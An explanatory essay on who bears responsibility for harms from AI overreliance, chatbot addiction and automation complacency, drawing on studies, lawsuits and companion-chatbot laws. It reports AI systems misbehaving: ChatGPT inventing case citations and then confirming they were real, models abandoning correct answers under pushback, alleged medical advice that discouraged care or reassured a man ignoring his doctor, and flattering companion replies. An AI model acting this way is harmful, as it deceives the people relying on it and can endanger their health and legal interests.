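The word "overreliance" implies a right amount of reliance. Passi and colleagues describe two ways of finding it, both from the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld. In an outcome-graded approach, reliance is appropriate if the user accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. In a strategy-graded approach, it is appropriate if the user had good reason to expect the AI to do better than they would have done alone.

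Fok and Weld imagine a task that people get right 60 percent of the time and an AI gets right 99.999 percent of the time. A person who is unsure of the answer should follow the AI. If the AI turns out to be wrong, that person has relied on it inappropriately under the outcome-graded approach, but not under the strategy-graded one.

Most studies judge reliance by its outcome, which is easy in a laboratory where the experimenter knows the answers. People tend to do the same after an accident, because the wrong answer is why they are discussing the case. Ibrahim and colleagues would extend this approach to open-ended uses such as advice, where they define overreliance as relying on the model and not getting the desired result. This may be a good way to measure how well a product serves thousands of people, but it would treat one injured person's bad luck as a fault.

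The strategy-graded approach is fairer to the individual, but someone has to say how reliable the system could be expected to be. The developer usually has the best evidence, and it writes the advertisements and the disclaimers. Published test scores don't help users much. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what a score of 85 percent on a standard exam for language models should mean to an everyday user. They also cite research showing that people are poor at predicting a model's performance on one task from its success at another.

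### When checking is worth the trouble

Nobody can check everything, so a definition that mentions "adequate verification" needs some account of what is adequate. A simple one compares costs. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check would catch, *L* the loss from an error that slips through, and *C* the cost of checking. A check is worth making when

*C* < *p* × *d* × *L*.

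Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI system to turn receipts into accounts. The system gets 3 percent of entries wrong. Checking an entry takes $5 worth of time and catches 80 percent of errors. An ordinary mistake costs $100 to sort out later, so a check saves an average of 0.03 × 0.8 × $100, or $2.40, and the bookkeeper would waste money by checking. But if a mistake would cost $5,000, a check saves an average of $120, and skipping it is careless.

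Now suppose the developer adds a feature that flags the least certain 10 percent of entries, and that these contain two thirds of the errors. A thousand entries contain 30 errors, and 20 of those are in the 100 flagged entries, so the flagged entries have an error rate of 20 percent.

| Entry | Error rate | Loss from a missed error | Average saving from a check | Worth $5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
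| Any entry, no flags | 3% | $100 | $2.40 | No |
| Any entry, no flags | 3% | $5,000 | $120 | Yes |
| Flagged | 20% | $100 | $16 | Yes |
| Not flagged | 1.1% | $100 | $0.89 | No |

If each mistake costs $100 and there are no flags, the sensible policy is to check none of the thousand entries and lose $3,000. Checking every entry would cost $5,000 and still miss six errors. With flags, the bookkeeper spends $500 checking 100 entries, catches 16 errors and loses $1,400 to the other 14, for a total of $1,900. The model's accuracy hasn't changed, but a careful person now checks the flagged entries because the developer has shown where to look.

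The developer could also make checks cheaper. If each entry linked to the relevant line of the receipt and a check then cost $2, checking every entry would save money even without flags. The developer largely determines how often the system errs, and strongly influences how visible the errors are and how long a check takes. The user is usually the one who knows how much harm a mistake would do, so users have a duty to slow down when the stakes are high. But they can only perform that duty well if somebody has told them roughly how often the system is wrong.

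The difficulty remains as models improve. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that errors become harder to detect as outputs become more convincing. If the error rate fell to 0.3 percent, but a check caught only a fifth of the subtler errors that remained, checking would save an average of $3 on a $5,000 risk, down from $120. The bookkeeper would be right to stop checking, but when an error got through, an observer who judged by outcomes would call it overreliance.

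Another weakness of the formula is that it counts the loss as the checker's own. When someone else bears the loss, the checker still saves time by not checking, so they will check too little.

### Lawyers who cited invented cases

This is one reason courts are so hard on lawyers who file fabricated citations. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury case. In 2023 the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief that cited six non-existent decisions generated by ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues say the lawyers did so unknowingly, and the one who did the research said he had not realised that ChatGPT's output could be false.

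He had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it had said they were. Asking a model to confirm its own answer catches few errors. Passi and colleagues report that language models also often apologise for correct answers when people challenge them, and replace them with wrong ones.

A proper check would have been cheap. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends $10 on a two-minute search for a case, and the search will expose nearly every invented case because it will find nothing. With a 3 percent error rate and a $5,000 loss per error, each search prevents an average loss of about $150. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. But he based the penalty on bad faith, and much of his criticism concerned what they did after Avianca's lawyers said they could not find the cases. The two lawyers stood by the citations instead of withdrawing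 them, and filed what purported to be the text of the decisions. "Overreliance" describes the first brief fairly well, but it understates the lawyers' fault in what followed.

Castel blamed the lawyers because court rules make lawyers gatekeepers, responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool. When lawyers fail in this role, he said, the other side wastes time and money exposing the deception, the court loses time it needs for other cases, and the client may lose good arguments. In 2024 a federal appeals court in New York held in *Park v. Kim* that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on. The High Court in London took a similar view in 2025, saying that a lawyer who puts AI research before the court is responsible for it, just as they would be for a trainee's work.

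The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, which held several hundred cases by the end of 2025. Many involve people representing themselves. They have no such professional duty, may not have access to a good legal database, and often turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer. Their fabricated citations look the same as those filed by lawyers, but the case for blaming them is much weaker.

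### Patients who followed ChatGPT's advice

Several people who sued OpenAI in 2026 say they or their relatives were harmed by following ChatGPT's health advice. Scott Winters, a former pastor, filed his suit in San Francisco on 22 July, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He had spent months asking the chatbot about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the complaint, ChatGPT told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner, and said the problem would be serious enough for professional attention only after another eight to ten episodes.

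FindLaw reports that one of Winters's doctors allegedly said the immobility had caused his embolism. If so, ChatGPT both delayed his treatment and recommended the rest that caused the clot. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, his lawyers also say that ChatGPT used his faith and trust against him.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a Chinese woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop taking lamotrigine, the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. She cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero and later died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has yet tested whether the taper contributed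 to her death.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines and doses before he went into hospital with mental health problems. His own part looks larger in this case. By his own account, reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), he had chosen to ignore his doctor, and ChatGPT reassured him about that choice. He already had the medical opinion a careful user would have sought, but if his allegation is true, OpenAI's product helped persuade him to disregard it.

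By the checking formula alone, these patients look at fault. A doctor's appointment is expensive for many Americans, but even a small chance of error justifies the expense when the possible loss is death. A patient can only make that calculation, though, after estimating how bad things might be, and Winters allegedly got his estimate from ChatGPT, which told him that the danger lay eight to ten episodes away. A lawyer who doubts a citation can look it up without asking the chatbot how much it matters, but a patient whom mistaken advice has convinced that his symptoms are minor has no reason to pay for a check.

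OpenAI says nobody should have relied on ChatGPT in this way. In a statement reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), its spokesman Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace professional care or diagnosis. The company said much the same in May, when a mother sued over her son Sam's fatal overdose. It added that his conversations were with an earlier version that is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

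Winters and Wan's parents accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. This also challenges OpenAI's standard of warranted trust. People are entitled to rely on someone who practises medicine, so if ChatGPT was doing that, the patients' reliance was reasonable and the fault lies in the advice. If ChatGPT was only a source of general information, they relied on it too much. The argument about overreliance in these cases is mostly about which description is right.

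OpenAI has made its description of ChatGPT's role harder to defend. In January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which encourages people to upload their medical records, according to Futurism's *Not a Doctor*. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for Sam's family, says the company knew that people were using ChatGPT as a "de facto medical triage system". She treats widespread reliance as a reason for stronger safeguards, and the family's suit attributes the bad advice to defective design. OpenAI can fairly reply that helping someone understand a test result is different from replacing their doctor. But telling a man how many more attacks to wait for is triage, and if ChatGPT did that, it stepped outside the role OpenAI describes.

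### How a friendly voice changed what people accepted

If overreliance came mainly from users' character, changing a chatbot's manner should make little difference to it. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested something close to this with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers are women who advise families on matters such as vaccination and childbirth, and most of them left school between the middle and final years.

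The researchers built mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same health advice in different voices. One was neutral, another cited what most local health workers do, a third told stories about a fellow worker, and the fourth spoke for the state health department. Each woman saw some correct and some deliberately wrong answers and said whether she would follow them. Some questions had clear answers, while others concerned situations where the official guidance is hard to carry out, such as when a mother wants to give birth in hospital but her family objects.

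| Voice | Wrong advice followed, clear questions | Wrong advice followed, difficult questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 56% | 53% |
| What most workers do | 57% | 80% |
| Story about a fellow worker | 90% | 100% |
| Health department | 9% | 7% |

People followed about 90 percent of the official voice's correct advice, so it did not simply put them off. Several women said its stiff tone made them stop and compare the answer with their training. One said she "didn't stop to think" when the storytelling chatbot confirmed something familiar.

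Each percentage is based on only about 10 to 20 answers, and saying "yes" to a researcher is easier than acting on bad advice in a village. Some wrong answers may also have been easier to refute than others. A health worker who remembers the guidelines can tell that the chatbot has misquoted them, but she cannot know what an unnamed colleague did. Even so, differences this large are hard to explain by the women's carelessness, since they came from the same group and answered the same questions.

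Wadhwa and colleagues doubt that the women were irrational. Experienced colleagues know which advice a family will accept and which clinic is within reach, so trusting them usually works. The women gave the chatbot the same trust, but it lacked the accountability that keeps a real colleague careful. The storytelling voice was by far the most popular, winning 53 of its 61 comparisons with the other voices, while the health department's voice won 11. A developer that chose the voice users liked best would have picked the one whose mistakes they were most likely to follow.

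### Disclaimers and explanations

The easiest remedy for overreliance is to warn people to be careful. In its terms of use, OpenAI tells customers not to treat ChatGPT's output as their sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Microsoft lists disclaimers among the ways to give users a realistic idea of what a system can do. It also asks its teams to test whether the messages work, and warns that many remedies for overreliance can backfire.

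A user who reads a permanent disclaimer that a chatbot can make mistakes learns that the error rate in the formula is above zero, but not how far above or which answers are doubtful. The bookkeeper in the example knew the error rate exactly and was still right not to check, until the flags showed where the errors were likely to be. A general disclaimer can protect someone who believed the system was infallible, and it may help the company in court, but it adds little for other users.

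More specific signals have worked better in the studies reviewed by Passi and colleagues. In one, people used a language model to research cars, and highlighting the model's lowest-confidence words more than doubled their accuracy, especially when the model was wrong. Programmers got no benefit from the same kind of highlighting, but it did help them to highlight the parts of the code they would probably need to edit. First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance without eliminating it, though they could also make people slower and less confident in the system.

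Explanations can make an AI system's answers easier to check. To check the answer that a maze has a way through, a user must solve the maze, unless the system also draws the path, which the user can check at a glance. In another study in the review, giving people relevant background facts cut their agreement with wrong answers from 61 to 47 percent, but it also made them more confident, even when the facts were wrong. Explanations that argued both for and against a claim improved accuracy by about 20 percent in cases where a one-sided explanation would have misled people. Microsoft cautions that including sources can make users trust an answer more, whether or not they open them.

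These results are mixed, but they make it hard to defend a company that relies on a footer alone. Better tools exist, at least for some tasks, and only the developer can build them into the product.

### AI literacy

Teaching people how AI systems fail is a more ambitious remedy, and there is a good case for it. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot know that a question about tablets comes from somebody taking methotrexate, but the patient does. What people learn also applies to other products, including those from careless developers. Teaching can correct misconceptions too. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which people often did not know that a model's explanation of its own answer can be unfaithful or inconsistent. They suggest plain summaries of what a model does well and badly, and games for younger users.

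They also expect diminishing returns from education when a system's design encourages overreliance, and the experience of lawyers shows why. After *Mata* made headlines around the world in 2023, few lawyers can have been unaware that chatbots invent cases, yet lawyers kept citing invented cases. More lawyers were also using AI each year, so the rate per user may have fallen. But a lawyer can clearly know in general that chatbots make things up and still believe the citation on the screen.

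Knowledge of the subject may protect people better than knowledge of AI. In Wadhwa and colleagues' study, the more experienced health workers were about 15 percent less trusting than the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. One veteran said she had seen everything in the tasks first-hand. Patients are unlikely to have this protection, since they usually ask about their health because they don't know the answer.

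A company deflects responsibility when it offers users AI literacy instead of fixing its product. Microsoft, by contrast, lists low AI literacy, lack of expertise and unfamiliarity with the task among the factors that raise the risk of overreliance, and asks its product teams to assess them before deciding on safeguards. In its worked example, a product is riskier because its users will be new to their jobs. A team that has recorded this risk can hardly blame users afterwards for not knowing better.

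### How large companies describe the risk

Few large companies mention the problem in public. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the annual reports, policies and other documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Six of the top 100 acknowledged "overreliance and unsafe use", a category that also includes emotional dependence, while 41 acknowledged discrimination. The researchers estimate that 1.5 percent of the top 1,000 acknowledge overreliance and unsafe use. A company may work on a risk without publishing anything about it, and the sample excludes developers such as OpenAI that were not publicly listed.

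The few that do mention it assign responsibility differently. Salesforce, which sells business software, warns of "automation bias, where users overly trust AI outputs without critical analysis". Microsoft advises customers of its Copilot assistant to be aware of overreliance, and gives the example of a doctor who accepts an incorrect output. SAP, another software company, tells the people who build its systems not to encourage users' affection or empathy. L'Oréal, the cosmetics company, promises not to "over rely on algorithmic decision-making without safeguards and human oversight", which makes the company the party that might trust too much.

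Sixteen of the top 100 companies acknowledged that AI can produce false information, more than twice as many as acknowledged that people might rely on it too much. Many companies that warn investors about wrong answers therefore do not mention, at least in these documents, the risk that customers and employees will believe them.

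## Addiction: a weakness of the person or a property of the product

A person can distrust everything a chatbot writes and still be unable to stop talking to it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) distinguish reliance, which concerns whether someone rightly accepts an output, from problematic use, which concerns whether they can control their engagement with the system. Journalists and lawyers tend to call any loss of control "addiction" and often stretch the word to cover milder conditions.

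| Term | Meaning | How it might look in the methotrexate patient |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | A lot of time spent, whatever the effect | Talks to the chatbot for hours most nights |
| Dependence | Needing something in order to feel or function normally | Cannot settle when the app is down |
| Problematic use | Use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life | Means to stop at eleven, stops at two, and is late for work |
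| Addiction | Seriously impaired control, with use continuing despite harm | Has lost the job, and has deleted and reinstalled the app five times |

The clinic's records would show only the heavy use. Hours are easy to count, but a person may spend them deliberately and enjoy them. Dependence isn't always a problem either. Someone who suddenly stops taking an antidepressant may have withdrawal symptoms even if they never craved it.

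Psychiatrists diagnose addiction from a pattern of behaviour. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5-TR (2022), lists eleven criteria for a substance use disorder, including taking more than intended, failing to cut down, withdrawal symptoms and carrying on despite harm. Two within a year are enough for a mild case. The manual fully recognises only one non-drug addiction, gambling disorder, and lists internet gaming disorder as needing more research. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, ICD-11, also recognises gaming disorder. A clinician using it looks for impaired control, gaming that takes priority over other activities, and continued gaming despite harm, but doesn't have to find withdrawal symptoms.

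Neither manual lists a disorder specific to chatbots or social media. ICD-11 has a catch-all entry for other addictive behaviours, which a clinician could perhaps use for a patient who cannot stop using a companion app. A company's lawyer can truthfully say that no manual recognises "chatbot addiction". A games company's lawyer could have said the same about gaming until the WHO adopted ICD-11 in 2019, even though some people already had trouble controlling their gaming.

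### Person, product or design

Suppose the methotrexate patient really cannot stop. One explanation is that the patient may be lonely, depressed or impulsive and might have become compulsive about something else. On that view, the remedy is treatment, and the company only provided an outlet for an existing problem.

Another explanation is that chatbots are addictive in themselves, as nicotine is. A companion that replies at any hour, for as long as the user wants, may be hard to stop using even if nobody designed it to be. A company that learns its chatbot is addictive should warn people, and perhaps keep children from using it, but it did nothing wrong merely by building a chatbot.

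A critic can also blame particular design choices, such as the evening messages, which the company could have left out. If the company added them because they increased the time people spent on the app, and ignored signs that some users could not stop, it is largely at fault.

In a lawsuit, the defendant can therefore use "addicted", or a similar word, to describe the plaintiff's history, while the plaintiff uses it to describe the product. Both descriptions can be accurate. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users would become compulsive without the evening messages, and 50 become compulsive with them. All 50 may have been depressed beforehand, but 30 of them would not have become compulsive if the company had sent no messages. Proof that a plaintiff was already depressed therefore does not rule out the design as a cause. If the company knew that its messages worked best on depressed people, the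 plaintiff's depression makes the company's conduct worse.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

A Los Angeles jury had to choose between these explanations in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known as K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), though The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial* says she joined Instagram at 9. She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, withdrew from her friends, and developed depression and a distorted view of her body.

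K.G.M.'s lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplaying videos, constant notifications, beauty filters and unpredictable rewards. They focused on design partly because a federal law, Section 230, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta argued that infinite scroll had only led her to other people's content. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this as a reason to end the case. She reasoned that a feature that drives somebody to keep watching can itself cause harm, even if the content is harmful too. Meta could still tell the jury that the content was to blame.

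At trial, the companies pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor. Their lawyers also questioned whether social media addiction exists, according to FOX 13's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. In his closing argument, Meta's lawyer played a video that appeared to show K.G.M.'s mother yelling at her.

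This was the vulnerable-person explanation, but it put more of the blame on the family than on the girl. Senator Marsha Blackburn later complained that the industry had tried to "blame parents and children", as the ABA Journal reported. K.G.M.'s mother had testified that she learned of the dangers from a television programme, long after her daughter began using the apps, and would never have given her a phone had she known earlier. Neither of them had seen any warning about Instagram's safety. If Meta knew of a danger that the mother didn't, it is hard to blame her for failing to guard against it. But this doesn't rebut the evidence of abuse, and abuse could have harmed K.G.M. whatever the apps did.

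Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked the jury why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. The question is fair for most products, but an allegation of addiction is a claim that people keep using something they would rather put down. According to an internal Meta memo, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps. Zuckerberg could read that figure as satisfaction and K.G.M.'s lawyers could read it as compulsion, so failed attempts to stop would be better evidence of addiction.

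On 25 March the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, assigning 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, bringing their totals to $4.2 million and $1.8 million. Two of the twelve jurors consistently dissented, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026), but only nine had to agree.

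The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) did not require jurors to diagnose anyone with addiction, and its questions about Meta do not use the word. Jurors had to decide whether Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, whether it failed to warn of a danger, and whether each failure was a "substantial factor" in the harm. A substantial factor need not be the only one, so jurors could accept that K.G.M. had suffered at home and still find against the companies. They also had to decide whether Meta should have known that Instagram was dangerous to a minor who used it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". They found that it should have, although K.G.M. was below Instagram's minimum age of 13 when she joined.

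A separate *Verdict Form* for damages had lines only for Meta and YouTube, whose percentages had to add up to 100. It left out K.G.M., her parents, and TikTok and Snap, which had settled before the trial, with no reason stated. Meta's 70 percent is therefore its share of the two companies' combined responsibility and doesn't show how much the jurors blamed her family.

On the same form, the jurors found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", which made punitive damages possible. In Stone's terms, this finding moves the companies from the inadvertent cell towards the intentional one.

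### Appeals and settlements

Kuhl refused a new trial in June, Insurance Journal reported. She noted that the court had repeatedly instructed jurors not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar (2026). MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence for K.G.M.'s harms, "including social media addiction". The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from K.G.M.'s lawyers, quotes her finding that Meta showed "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

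Since the verdict, the companies have settled one case after another:

- In May, Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with the Breathitt school district days before a federal trial, leaving Meta as the only defendant, according to Daily Journal's *3 social media giants settle with first bellwether plaintiff* (2026).
- In July, the same three companies had reached agreements with a plaintiff known as R.K.C., again leaving Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Snap Nears Settlement of Addiction Case Ahead of Jury Trial* (2026). More than 3,000 individual complaints were then pending.
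- In late October, a Los Angeles court began choosing jurors for a trial of Meta and Snap over features such as endless scrolling, as described in CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. Both settled before selection ended, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* and *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

In the largest settlement, Meta agreed in August to pay American states about $17 billion to end a federal trial, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Clausen and Fernandez (2026), in *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*, count 47 states and mention new child-safety measures, while Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports $17.1 billion and 29 states.

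That is more than 2,800 times K.G.M.'s award, but a settlement doesn't establish who was at fault. Law360 also describes the states' case as one about Meta hiding harms to young people. A company can be guilty of concealment whether or not its product is clinically addictive, and a state can prove it from the company's own documents without first working out what in one girl's childhood harmed her.

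### What a year of chatbot use predicted

The evidence about chatbots is much thinner. Suh and colleagues followed up a 2024 experiment in which 89 adults talked to a chatbot about personal struggles and stress for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. A year later, 114 of the 149 participants answered ten questions about problematic use, such as whether they were preoccupied with AI or whether it interfered with their lives.

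Most had little trouble. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, only seven people scored above the midpoint, and nobody averaged 4 or more. Those who had said in 2024 that they used AI partly for company, or partly to escape their problems, scored about half a point higher than those who hadn't. Emotional use accounted for 77 percent of the link between social motives and later problems, and frequency of use accounted for 22 percent.

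These results don't show that the person is to blame rather than the product. People bring their own motives to a product, but its design can also encourage emotional use. The researchers didn't compare designs, so they could not have detected a feature that made things worse. They also measured emotional use and the problems at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. The link between the two is also partly circular, because the scale they adapted counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom.

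Age was the only personal characteristic that clearly predicted problems, and older people had more of them. Suh and colleagues call this part of their study inconclusive because the sample was small. Many of the people who might have been most at risk had also dropped out. Of the dropouts, 74 percent had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47 percent of those who stayed, and the dropouts were more impulsive. Only three participants were 25 or younger.

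The experiment is some evidence against the idea that chatbots addict whoever uses them. A year later, the participants whom researchers had told to confide in a chatbot every day had no detectably higher level of problematic use than the others. But ten minutes a day for five weeks is little exposure compared with K.G.M.'s years of use.

The researchers also left out two questions from the original scale because another part of their survey covered similar ground. One asked about anxiety when ChatGPT was unavailable and the other about failed attempts to cut down, which are close to the clinical signs of withdrawal and loss of control. A high score therefore indicates trouble with AI use, but it would be a mistake to report the seven high scorers as addicts.

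### The precautions companion users take

In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) mainly examine who does the work of keeping companion apps safe. They interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years. Several described addiction or dependence, and one asked researchers to name addiction explicitly instead of treating it as a side effect of something else. Another said a change of model felt like having the companion "ripped out of my arms".

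These users mostly managed the risks alone. One regularly reminded himself that he was talking to a language model and made sure he could stop using it. Others asked for criticism because the default responses were flattering. When users complained to the companies, some were blamed for misuse. A Replika moderator suggested that one user had probably tried to break the app's safeguards, and another participant said a developer told people who complained of unwanted behaviour that they must have prompted it themselves.

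Eom and colleagues conclude that "responsibility runs inversely to control", because the company can alter or delete a companion overnight and the user has to cope. They aimed to challenge explanations based on users' psychology, recruited through Reddit groups for companion users, and did not check the stories independently. The interviews therefore can't show how common this is, but they do show that people can recognise a risk, take sensible precautions and still feel unable to leave, so information alone may not be enough to protect them.

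### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that they had designed the chatbots to seem human and to keep children hooked. According to her complaint, Sewell looked for other devices when his parents took his phone away, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character he loved.

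If those details are accurate, they fit loss of control and withdrawal better than almost anything in the research on adults. A therapist diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder some months after he started using the app. A defence lawyer could argue that these conditions were the real cause, and Garcia's lawyers could argue that they were an early effect of the app.

No jury decided between them, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, without publishing the terms. Judge Anne Conway had allowed most of the claims to go ahead in May 2025. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025. This change, like xAI's changes to Grok, came before any court had found fault, and it suggests that the company could have acted sooner.

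### The companion laws

New York and California have both put duties on companies that offer AI companions. Their laws use "operator" for such a company, not for a worker like the nurse. As enacted in 2025, the main duties were these:

| | California, SB 243 | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Saying that it is AI | Whenever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, and always to known minors | To all users at the start of a conversation (at most once a day) and every three hours |
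| Breaks | A reminder to known minors every three hours | None required |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures to protect known minors | None required |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

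The crisis protocols put a real duty on the company, but the notices do less to address compulsion. The company need never show a break reminder to a California teenager who talks to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night. A notice that a chatbot is not human corrects a false belief that many heavy users do not hold. Eom and colleagues make a related criticism, that usage warnings rely on people choosing to stop once they know the risk.

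An early draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other techniques for increasing engagement. This requirement was the part of the bill that most directly treated addiction as a matter of design, and legislators removed it before the bill passed. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that China took the design approach in 2026, with rules that prohibit companies from engineering emotional dependence, and that major platforms responded by removing companion functions altogether, which cut off millions of users.

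### Attachment and illness

Bye and Kuhlmann think that companies, regulators and clinicians have gone much too far in treating users of companion chatbots as confused or unwell. They accept that some products exploit people, and that children and people in crisis need protection, but they object to a general presumption that anyone who forms a bond with a chatbot has made an error. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, many users protested that they had lost something important, and commentators cited the protests as proof of dangerous dependence. Bye and Kuhlmann call this "converting testimony into symptom". Users then can't defend themselves, because anything they say in favour of the chatbot counts as further evidence of their dependence.

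Grief at losing access to a companion proves very little about addiction. People also grieve for friends, pets and cancelled television programmes, so a questionnaire that counts such distress will count ordinary attachment too. The clinical criteria offer some protection against this error if people apply them. Someone who talks to an AI companion every evening, sleeps well and keeps up with work and friends has a habit rather than an addiction. Suh and colleagues cite similar warnings against treating frequent use as a disorder without evidence of impaired control or disruption to the person's life.

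The charge that calling users addicted casts them as unreliable judges of their own lives applies less well to lawsuits. K.G.M. testified that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction, and the companies' lawyers disputed her account. The interviewee who asked researchers to take addiction seriously was a self-described positive advocate for AI. In such cases, blaming the design means accepting the user's own account.

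It is harder to know what to do when an adult says their relationship with a chatbot is good for them and their family disagrees. People can hide compulsive use, even from themselves, so their word isn't always enough. But the family should have to point to something other than the relationship itself, such as a lost job or repeated failures to stop. Bye and Kuhlmann add that some isolated people would have no conversation at all without a chatbot, and that anyone proposing to take it away ought to take that loss into account.

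Their remaining complaint, that the frame goes beyond the evidence, is largely correct for chatbots. The best longitudinal study found few people with serious problems and tested no design features, and Garcia's case ended before a jury could weigh the facts. Regulators can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a court needs to assign blame, especially when the measure is as easy to implement as a crisis referral. They would need a much stronger case to remove a companion that millions of people use.

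Developers are in the best position to supply the missing evidence. A developer could switch off evening notifications for a random half of its adult users, then ask both groups six months later whether they had tried and failed to cut down. Outside researchers cannot easily do this because they don't control the product.

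## Automation complacency: when the human monitor is said to have stopped watching

Some people's only role with an AI system is to watch it and step in when it fails, as the nurse's was in the methotrexate case. When one of them misses a failure, investigators often speak of automation complacency, meaning reduced monitoring of an automated system that usually works.

Automation complacency overlaps with automation bias and distraction. In slides published by the National Academies, people are complacent when they stop monitoring a system and miss its failure, and they show automation bias when they follow its recommendations without looking at the underlying data. A nurse who only skims the transcripts is complacent, but she shows automation bias if she reads one carefully, doubts the dose and then defers to the chatbot's answer. Distraction can happen without automation, as when a driver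 crashes while adjusting the radio. But people with little to do are easily distracted, so complacency often leads to distraction.

### Why reliable machines are hard to watch

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to find out why radar operators missed submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and report the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour, although they had nothing else to do.

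Automation gives people another reason to look away. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of them when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. People who had only the engine gauges to watch did well either way, so spotting the faults was not too hard in itself.

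Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained them in terms of attention. A person with several tasks can't watch everything, and there is nothing to do when they check a machine that is working properly. After a few hundred checks, the person looks less often and spends the time on tasks that go wrong when neglected. Most of the time this is sensible. When the machine does fail, the person is looking elsewhere, or looks at the right gauge without taking it in. This happens to both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't prevent it.

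A better machine can therefore have a worse monitor. Suppose the clinic's chatbot gives 100,000 answers, and the nurse's attention falls as its errors become rarer. These figures are invented:

| Chatbot's error rate | Errors | Share the nurse catches | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 40% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 20% | 80 |

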